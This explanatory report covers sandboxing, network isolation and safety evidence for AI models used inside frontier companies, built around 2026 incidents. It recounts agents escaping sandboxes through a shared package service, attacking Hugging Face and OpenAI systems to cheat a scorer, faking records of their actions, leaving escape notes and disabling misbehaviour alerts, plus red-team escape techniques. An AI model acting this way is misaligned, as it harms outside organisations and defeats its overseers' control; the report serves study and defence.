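# Sandboxing and safety evidence for AI models used inside frontier AI companies

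## What internal deployment is and why it carries its own risks

Internal deployment means that a company uses an AI model it built for practical work, whether or not the public can use it too. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give a new model to their staff weeks or months before they offer it to customers, and they never offer some models at all. Staff use these models to write software, run experiments and help build the next model.

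Safety testing has mostly focused on the moment of release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that people inside a company can misuse an unreleased model, that the model may act against its developer's intentions, and that even a model in storage is dangerous if somebody steals it. Real cases supported the argument in 2026, when models that no customer could use broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems.

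### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company stores the model as weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. High-scoring behaviour is not always what the developer intended, and a model can learn to score well by cheating.

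A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights from one point in training. Checkpoints of the same model can differ in ways that matter for safety, so a test result for one may not apply to another with the same name. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi describes a case from November 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos 5.2, a variant of a model codenamed Model 3. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

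An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by running code and using tools. Ordinary software executes the commands the model writes and returns the results to it until the task is done. The damage an agent can do depends heavily on the machine where those commands run. This is the reason for using a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits what a program or model inside it can read, change or contact. Containment is the broader term for all measures that keep a model from reaching systems it is not authorised to use.

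### One coding agent, three stages

A company first trains and tests a model in a research stage. Internal deployment begins when employees start using the model for practical work. Some models then move to external deployment, when customers or the public get access. A hypothetical coding agent illustrates what changes from one stage to the next.

In the research stage, the agent solves practice problems in a sandbox. It works on a copy of the code, and nobody depends on that copy. The copy contains no working passwords or access keys, though it may contain dummy ones. The sandbox either blocks internet access or allows only a narrow connection for downloading standard software.

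Then an engineer gives the agent a real task, such as making the company's training software run faster. The agent can now read the company's private code, and it holds credentials that let it submit changes and start jobs on the company's computers. It may well have a web connection for looking up documentation. If it makes a mistake or does something worse, it affects live systems.

After release, customers run the agent on their own code, with their own credentials and whatever internet access they allow. The agent has far more users, some of them hostile, but it cannot reach the developer's own training software. During internal deployment, the middle stage, the company's newest model has access to the company's most sensitive systems.

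In practice, companies don't separate these stages so neatly. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts any released model as internally deployed if staff run it with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The research stage also carries risk, because it is only as safe as the sandbox. The best-known break-ins of 2026 began in tests, before anyone had given the models practical work.

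### Why internal use differs from public release

Companies train public models to refuse dangerous requests. They also add external safeguards, which are classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) and monitors (automated systems that inspect what a model is doing and raise alerts). A company can remove either kind of safeguard. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were released together, are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

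Companies often have good reasons to remove safeguards from models they use internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists "helpful-only" models, which lack built-in safeguards and are used for evaluations and safety research. It also lists "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to deceive or cheat in order to study that behaviour, and models that developers have tuned for dangerous skills to find out how much harm misuse could cause after a release. Some of these variants may never go through a full evaluation, because nobody plans to release them.

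*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that the companies had not deployed internal safeguards. Chan did not cite a specific case, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off during the tests in which their models broke into other companies. Those admissions concern only test runs, so they don't show what safeguards are in place when employees use the models day to day.

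Internal deployment also differs in what the models can access. Companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, according to *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. METR examined agents' work more closely in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. An internal agent may be working on the software that is supposed to contain it, whereas an outside customer's agent might damage that customer's product.

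Fewer outsiders are in a position to notice problems with an internal model. Thousands of outside users and researchers can probe a public model from its first day, but only the few outsiders whom the company invites, such as METR, can probe an internal one. One unreleased OpenAI model got onto the internet against instructions and posted its benchmark results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* estimates that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened. Even invited outsiders can publish only part of what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's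 work harder to check. He defended them in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would help other developers go faster.

Internal use does have an advantage, because the company knows who its users are and can withdraw a model without breaking anyone's product. OpenAI withdrew the model involved in the GitHub episode and put it back into internal use after improving the safeguards. Transformer points out that no law required it to do so.

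### Four routes to harm

A model may act without authorisation on networks outside the environment its developer assigned it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, to cheat on the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not even passengers. In the most extreme case, a model copies its own weights to a server that the developer doesn't control.

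A model may also corrupt research, including the research that shapes its successors. It would have many opportunities at Anthropic, which has said that Claude writes over 80% of its internal code. Transformer describes hypothetical cases in which a model alters the code behind an experiment, hides an inconvenient result or steers researchers towards dead ends. Such sabotage is hard to catch because honest research also produces many wrong and puzzling results. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internally deployed OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints.

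Employees are another source of danger. Someone with access to a helpful-only model could direct it to mount a large cyberattack, and the model would not refuse, though the public version might. This hypothetical example comes from Transformer and is not based on a known case.

Finally, an outsider may steal the weights and run the model without any safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that the leading companies could probably stop criminal gangs but not a well-resourced state. The closest example is from April 2026, when a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. They were able to use the model, which is less serious than copying its weights, but they did so on the day Anthropic launched its limited release.

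The routes can overlap, since a model that copies itself to an outside server has in effect stolen its own weights. From here on, this report focuses mainly on harm across networks, meaning damage or unauthorised access that a model causes on systems beyond its assigned environment, inside or outside the company.

### How far internal models run ahead

The length of the internal period varies, and companies seldom publish it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says Claude Mythos Preview was available internally for "at least six weeks" before its public announcement. The announcement opened the model only to selected organisations, so everyone else waited longer. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic had by then held Claude Mythos back from the public for four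 months "and counting". It warns against relying on such delays unless the company also delays development and internal deployment. Delaying release alone just lengthens the time during which only the company has the model.

More recent models show a similar lag. METR's assessment of Anthropic covers three unreleased models from 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training ended in July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4. Mythos 5.2, the variant of Model 3, came out within days of METR's report of 5 November, between five weeks and a little over three months after training ended. By then Anthropic already had Model 4.

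The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models can be measured with the AECI, which Anthropic uses to track its progress. The AECI is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. In *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), the Chinese outlet 新智元 relayed scores from METR's report of 178.6 for the internal Model 4, 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two Claude models were public at the time. Model 4 led the better of them by about four points, roughly twice the gap between the two. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart in METR's report to calculate an average gap of about five points between late February and late September 2026, but this average is not METR's own finding.

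METR also measures models by time horizon, which is easier to picture than an index score. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out of the pilot with four companies, drew on access to their most capable internal models. According to Metavert's summary in *METR Benchmarking*, the best public models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half, and METR judged that internal models could probably manage three to four hours. At a 50% success rate, the estimates were about 12 hours for public models and 16 or more for internal ones, but the uncertainty range for the public figure was 5 to 61 hours, so that comparison is weak evidence.

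The gap also hides how fast models are improving. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Companies also have a strong incentive to use new models immediately. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. The ratings come from informal polls and METR calls them hard to interpret, but they suggest why staff would not want to wait for a public release.

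### Cannot, prevented, not inclined

Someone who calls an internal model safe may be making any of three claims. The example is again the coding agent, and the worry is that it will break into another company's network.

One claim is that the agent lacks the skill to cause harm, even if it tries and nothing stops it. The evidence is a series of determined attempts that fail. This evidence goes out of date quickly, since the next checkpoint may succeed, and it is weak if the testers did not elicit the model's full capabilities.

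A company can instead claim that something prevents the agent from doing it. The sandbox may have no route to the internet, the agent's credentials may give no access to outside systems, or a monitor may halt the session. This claim is about the company's systems more than about the model. It holds for the setup the company tested, and an engineer can change that setup by opening a single network connection.

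The last is that the agent is not inclined to do it, and would leave the other network alone even if it had the skill and the access. The evidence for this is the agent's behaviour across many situations, which testers can only sample. An agent can also do harm without malice. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to do well on a test.

METR's Frontier Risk Report uses a similar division. Backlist's repost of METR's summary, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, lists the findings under "means", "motive" and "opportunity". Means corresponds to what the agent can do, motive to what it is inclined to do, and opportunity to the obstacles the company has put in its way.

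These claims are easy to confuse. A year without incidents may show that the sandbox held, or only that no model tried to get out, but it does not show that no model could. Testing one claim can also weaken another. To find out whether a model can attack a network, a company has to let it try without its usual refusals, which removes one of the safeguards against an attack for the length of the test.

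The distinction matters for any safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A good sandbox cannot contain a stolen copy of the weights, and a well-disposed model may still follow an employee who lies to it about the purpose of a job. Showing that the model is unable to cause the harm would cover all four routes, but this becomes harder to defend as models become more capable.

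## Cases in which internal models reached outside systems

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of an internal model breaking into another company. It began with minor workarounds in May, some of which OpenAI staff saw at the time. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's August technical report.

### Warning signs, May to early July

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access. The agents inside still needed standard software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal service that fetched packages from the internet for them. Because many sandboxes shared this service, it connected agents that were supposed to work alone. It was also a possible way out of the sandboxes.

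On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get the files through the package service, but it left a file of its own there. Four days later, an agent in another run left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the public internet.

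An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know about the message board or what it meant.

The next alert involved ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards off. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised the alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

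On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Responders then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it. They reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

### The breach and its discovery

By the next day agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt service and had started a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them with the others. Agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from access to that one server to administrator-level access across several groups of the company's machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. During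 this period they also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used somebody's account at a service that OpenAI does not name.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its announcement of 16 July, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, described an intrusion driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not yet know whose system it was. Hugging Face went to the police before it found out, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code for its investigators. According to Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, they switched to GLM 5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, and used it to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

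OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI's agents were still active and had turned to OpenAI's internal systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected to the package service. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. The agents made their deepest intrusion into OpenAI's systems in the five and a half hours between, when they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

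On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its own clean-up, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. This was nine days after the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

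### What the agents were trying to do

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board by 13 July. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. Each agent was a separate running copy of a model. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

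Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answer for any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

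More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, and one described it as "arguably unauthorized". Many joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These were small tests aimed at the scorer rather than at human reviewers.

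The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The approximate counts and the broad sequence of events are probably sound, since they match OpenAI's account. The explanations of motive depend more on which excerpts the model chose.

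### A failure of alignment and of security

OpenAI first treated the episode as a security incident. By late August, according to the summary in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company had concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment here means that a model pursues what its developer intends.

The security failure was that one shared service gave isolated agents a route to each other and to the internet, and a rebuild that closed the known flaws left others open. The evidence for an alignment failure comes from the research model's training records, where OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent during one training run. Some of these attempts earned high scores, so the training reinforced them. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored,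 copied it and got full reward.

Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that describing a model as having "gone rogue" blames the model instead of the people who ran the experiment. The record partly supports him. Staff saw the warning signs, let a compromised test continue and restarted testing within days of an outage the agents had caused. But poor security doesn't explain everything that happened. The agents had instructions to attack one assigned target through one specific flaw, and hundreds of them attacked an unrelated company. In July, OpenAI could not truthfully have claimed that its models were unable to do harm, prevented from doing it or disinclined to do it.

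### Other cases at OpenAI

The model that posted to GitHub did much less damage, because it leaked OpenAI's own research and harmed nobody else's systems. OpenAI had trained it to work alone for very long periods and gave it the task of speeding up the training of a small language model on a public benchmark. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, while the benchmark's rules asked for results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules. It found a weakness in its sandbox after about an hour, at a point where earlier models had stopped trying. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

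The Australian case was more serious. On 18 June an experimental, internal-only model was assigned to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but it gained non-public access to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

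OpenAI discovered this only in mid-August, during a review it began because of Hugging Face. It did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, when it wrote to a general email address. 444's *Az OpenAI egyik ágense feltört egy ausztrál kormányzati weboldalt* (2026) reports that staff checked that mailbox once a day, saw the message on 11 September and notified the national cyber security centre on 15 September. OpenAI was therefore responsible for almost all of the three-month delay. The company has since apologised for how it handled the case.

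Transluce, an independent research lab, found that OpenAI agents working on other research tasks had probed three more websites for security flaws in May and June after ordinary requests for data failed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that Transluce saw no successful break-in but could not rule one out, because it had only public traces to work from. Transluce's earliest clear example of an agent escalating in this way dates from 6 March, two months before the first warning signs in OpenAI's account of the July attack.

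On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations. It generally withholds their names, but MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that they included the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports another escape at OpenAI on 20 September, when an agent got from a training sandbox onto the internet and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) adds that the agent got past a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had begun rebuilding its research environments after July, so this escape is evidence that the new controls still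 had gaps. It is also evidence that OpenAI had become faster at responding, since it stopped this agent in hours but had needed more than a week to link its own agents to the Hugging Face incident.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that the tests went back to April and that one model's malicious software package had run on 15 systems. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal-only model.

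Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* contrasts models that exploited flaws to get out with models that were told they were in a simulation but had an open route to the internet because of a configuration error. Anthropic's tests fall into the second group. A model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may attack it without meaning to exceed its instructions, so these cases reveal less about what the models are inclined to do than the July attack does. They are just as serious as failures of containment, and arguably more basic, because the models didn't need to exploit a flaw to get out.

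Much less is publicly known about Meta's incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* mentions that Meta also acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta with Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported incidents months after they happened. Neither article identifies Meta's targets or describes the harm, and neither mentions Google.

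### Training, tests and employee use

The table lists the main cases. It includes an October case in which no model reached an outside system, because that case shows ordinary internal work most clearly.

| Case | Date (2026) | Stage | Boundary that failed | Who noticed | How long it took | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GitHub post | By mid-May | Unclear: test or employee use | Sandbox's block on outside access | OpenAI | Unclear | Leak of OpenAI's own research |
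| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | Training or test | Portal's access controls | OpenAI | About two months | Loss of internal files and credentials; no sign of access to patient records |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Test | Shared package service | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Public by 16 July; OpenAI made the link after nine days | Code run on 41 servers; loss of credentials, some private data and four code repositories |
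| OpenAI: own research cluster | 13–19 July | Test | Package service and separation between sandbox and host machine | OpenAI | Up to six days; five and a half hours from alert to first shutdowns | Agents read 956 secrets and gained administrator control |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Test | Misconfigured network | Anthropic | Up to about four months before disclosure | Unauthorised access; malicious package on 15 systems |
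| Meta | Unclear | Test before release | Unclear | Unclear | Reportedly months before disclosure | Access to real systems; extent unclear |
| OpenAI: training sandbox | 20 September | Training | Network filter | OpenAI | Two and a half hours to stop the agent | Questions to an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI: weakened alerts | Disclosed 20 October | Internal coding work | Monitoring system | OpenAI | Unclear | Weaker monitoring; no outside party listed |

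None of the confirmed break-ins clearly happened while an employee was using a model for practical work. In the October case, which comes closest to everyday use, OpenAI's agents were performing two internal coding tasks when they weakened and switched off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaving models. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that the company had no "satisfying explanation" for this.

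Two other cases are hard to classify as either internal use or testing. OpenAI introduces the GitHub post as a lesson from "limited internal use", but then describes the episode as part of an internal evaluation. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, but a small number of employees also used the research model behind it for internal research. OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used that model from the METR and Redwood report, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model was to ordinary deployment.

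These cases do not show that employee use is safe, because OpenAI's review began with records from training and evaluation and so was most likely to find incidents there. However, the July test was unusually provocative, with impossible tasks, missing safeguards and thousands of agents running at once. OpenAI reported that in preliminary experiments, the setup and instructions used in its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about customers' use, but about employees' use only where staff work under the same conditions.

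Nobody has a reliable total, and the three figures given here count different things, none of them break-ins alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers, including faked results as well as escapes. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. According to an Axios report summarised in ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, some from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and most with no known outside harm.

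### Pauses and other responses

OpenAI first stopped ExploitGym, blocking it completely by 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and of models derived from it. But responders found another checkpoint from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

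The pauses then extended to models that had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run, which started again on 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

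After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. This would also have restricted employees who used the models as agents. In *What Also Happened*, thezvi credits OpenAI for pausing and for responding faster than before, but criticises it for releasing news of further incidents slowly and on Friday afternoons. On 16 September the company had promised to disclose cases of misbehaviour sooner, even before it had finished investigating or fixing them. It published six earlier cases the same day, including one from April in which an agent uploaded files to the public internet to share them with other agents, although they were supposed to use only local files.

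## How sandboxes and network isolation contain a model

OpenAI's models got out of their sandboxes in July and again in September 2026, although neither environment should have had a route to the internet. A sandbox for an AI agent has barriers around the programs the agent starts and around the machine and network they run on. The model's weights are usually on separate servers that exchange text with the sandbox, so even a well-built sandbox needs at least one outside connection.

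### The layers from the inside outwards

The innermost barrier limits what each process, or running program, can do. The operating system can confine a process to certain files, cap its memory use and refuse some of its requests. If the coding agent from the earlier example tries to delete files outside its working copy, the operating system blocks it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits, so a flaw in the kernel can defeat them. They can also fail if an engineer gives the process broader permissions than its task needs.

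A container gives a group of processes its own files and network connections, so programs in one container normally cannot access those in another. Containers start quickly and cost little to run, which matters to a company that runs thousands of agents at once. But all the containers on a machine share the same kernel, and an agent that gains control of it can escape its own container and enter the others. An agent can also do this without any flaw in the software if the container is set up carelessly, for example if an engineer gives it administrator rights over the whole machine.

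A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Even an agent that takes over that kernel controls only the simulated computer. The hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine, enforces this limit, but a flaw in the hypervisor can let the agent escape. Virtual machines on the same hardware also share a processor, which programs can sometimes use to pass signals from one virtual machine to another. A company can avoid this by running a risky job alone on a physical machine, which costs more.

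An agent with a valid password or access key can enter a system without breaking its security. Narrow credentials keep an agent away from systems its task does not involve, but only if engineers issue each key for one purpose and a short time, and store powerful keys where agents cannot read them. A common fault is standing privilege, access that an account keeps permanently in case somebody needs it.

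Two years before the July attack, OpenAI had a policy of "least privilege" access for researchers and required several people to approve access to sensitive resources, according to MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024). OpenAI designed these controls mainly to protect its weights and algorithms from theft, and they did not stop its own agents from reading 956 stored secrets in July 2026.

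Internal network boundaries divide a company's machines into zones and restrict the connections between them, so that an agent that controls one server cannot simply move to another. These restrictions rely on an accurate list of which machines need to communicate, which can go out of date when, for example, an engineer opens a connection for an experiment and forgets to close it. A service that several zones can reach is a more basic problem, because it connects those zones even when every rule on the list is correct.

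The outermost layer blocks traffic to the public internet. The strictest form is an air gap, in which the system has no connection to outside networks. More often, a company uses a firewall that refuses all outgoing traffic except for a few listed exceptions, so the protection depends on what is on that list. Engineers can easily overlook the exception for the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses and is used by almost all networked software. According to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the model got out through a DNS misconfiguration on 20 September.

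### How a shared service undoes isolation

If a sandbox can connect to a trusted internal machine, its security depends on everything that machine can do. The sandbox can therefore fail even if that is the only connection on the network diagram.

In the July attack, that machine was the package service, a store of ready-made software that many sandboxes shared. It accepted files from agents and fetched new ones from the internet, so it connected the sandboxes to each other, and any agent that took control of it could use it to get out.

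According to Jessica Ji, a research analyst at Georgetown University cited in *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), neither OpenAI nor the package store's supplier had known about the flaw the agents used. A company cannot patch a flaw it does not know about, but it can limit what an attacker gains by exploiting it. A store that holds fixed copies of approved packages, accepts no uploads and has no internet connection might contain the same bug, but an agent that took it over would gain little. This design is less convenient, because somebody has to add each new package from a separate machine while researchers wait.

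After July, OpenAI cut many of the connections its models could use to reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that it kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI then had its own agents attack these services. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one, which gave them limited forms of internet access.

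Such services are hard to do without, because engineers need to know whether a job is still running and security teams need records of what happens inside the sandbox. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing requires outside connections. A company that wants to watch its agents closely therefore needs a channel for the records and has to secure it against the agents.

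### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI began the rebuild by pausing research-cluster jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, set out the conditions under which those jobs could resume.

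Stronger sandboxes became mandatory for any job that runs code written by a model and for any software that a model's output could compromise. Even a program that only reads an agent's answer to score it may contain a flaw that certain answers could trigger.

OpenAI adopted the principle that compromising one job or one supporting service must not by itself give an agent access to the internet or another internal network. This responds directly to the package store incident, where a single break-in was enough to gain such access. Engineers can check the principle by taking each component in turn, assuming that an agent controls it completely, and tracing what the agent could then reach. The principle does not protect against an agent that compromises two components one after the other.

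OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. It applied the strictest rules to all cyber-related work and to Astra, a model then in development that OpenAI thought might be capable of severe cyberattacks. Many jobs were still on hold in mid-August because they had not yet moved to the new environment. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

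OpenAI also replaced the live web with what it calls an "offline world", a large indexed store of saved web pages that models can search and browse during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but can communicate only with agents OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI says training and "most evaluation" do not need the live internet.

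If an agent attacks a website in the offline store, it damages only a copy. But a saved page cannot respond in all the ways a live site does, so agents get less practice with real conditions. A model trained largely on copies may also learn to treat every website as a copy, and continue to do so with real sites after release. OpenAI has not reported such an effect, but Anthropic suspects that something similar contributed to its own incidents, in which models had been told that their environments were simulated. The offline store is also itself a service that many agents use. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September, which The Indian Express summarises, recommend attacking every service a model could touch during training, such as the internet cache.

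The new design failed at first. One configuration error was enough to cause the escape of 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced its rule about single compromises. An 11-day pause followed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers of containment. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network and cloud perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The perimeter matters most for preventing harm to outsiders, since it should still hold after an agent has escaped its virtual machine.

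### What the red-teaming found

To test the structure, OpenAI told teams of agents to break out of it. The agents ran on OpenAI's strongest hacking models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. TechCentral.ie reports that the effort used hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more text than any human security team could produce.

The agents succeeded at every layer. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, groups the results into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. Some of the flaws were previously unknown ones in open-source software, and others were configuration mistakes in services that OpenAI runs itself. In some cases, agents passed messages between separate machines through the hardware.

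OpenAI patched software, tightened its network rules and reported the flaws to the suppliers. It contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and to Moby, gVisor and Kata Containers, three open-source projects for running or isolating containers. It also added checks for covert communication between agents and improved the systems that monitor agents and shut them down. On 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. It has since reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming.

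OpenAI said that in the exercise it found no way onto the internet that was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from its monitors, according to a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Agents did reach the live internet during the tests, but OpenAI is saying that doing so took real effort or would have set off an alert. The assurance therefore depends on monitoring as well as isolation, and an alert is less useful against an agent that needs only a few minutes to do damage.

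The exercise is still better evidence than a review by human engineers would have been, because the attackers were about as capable as the models the environment has to contain. That advantage shrinks with each new checkpoint. OpenAI accepts that future models may find weaknesses its current ones missed, so it continues the tests.

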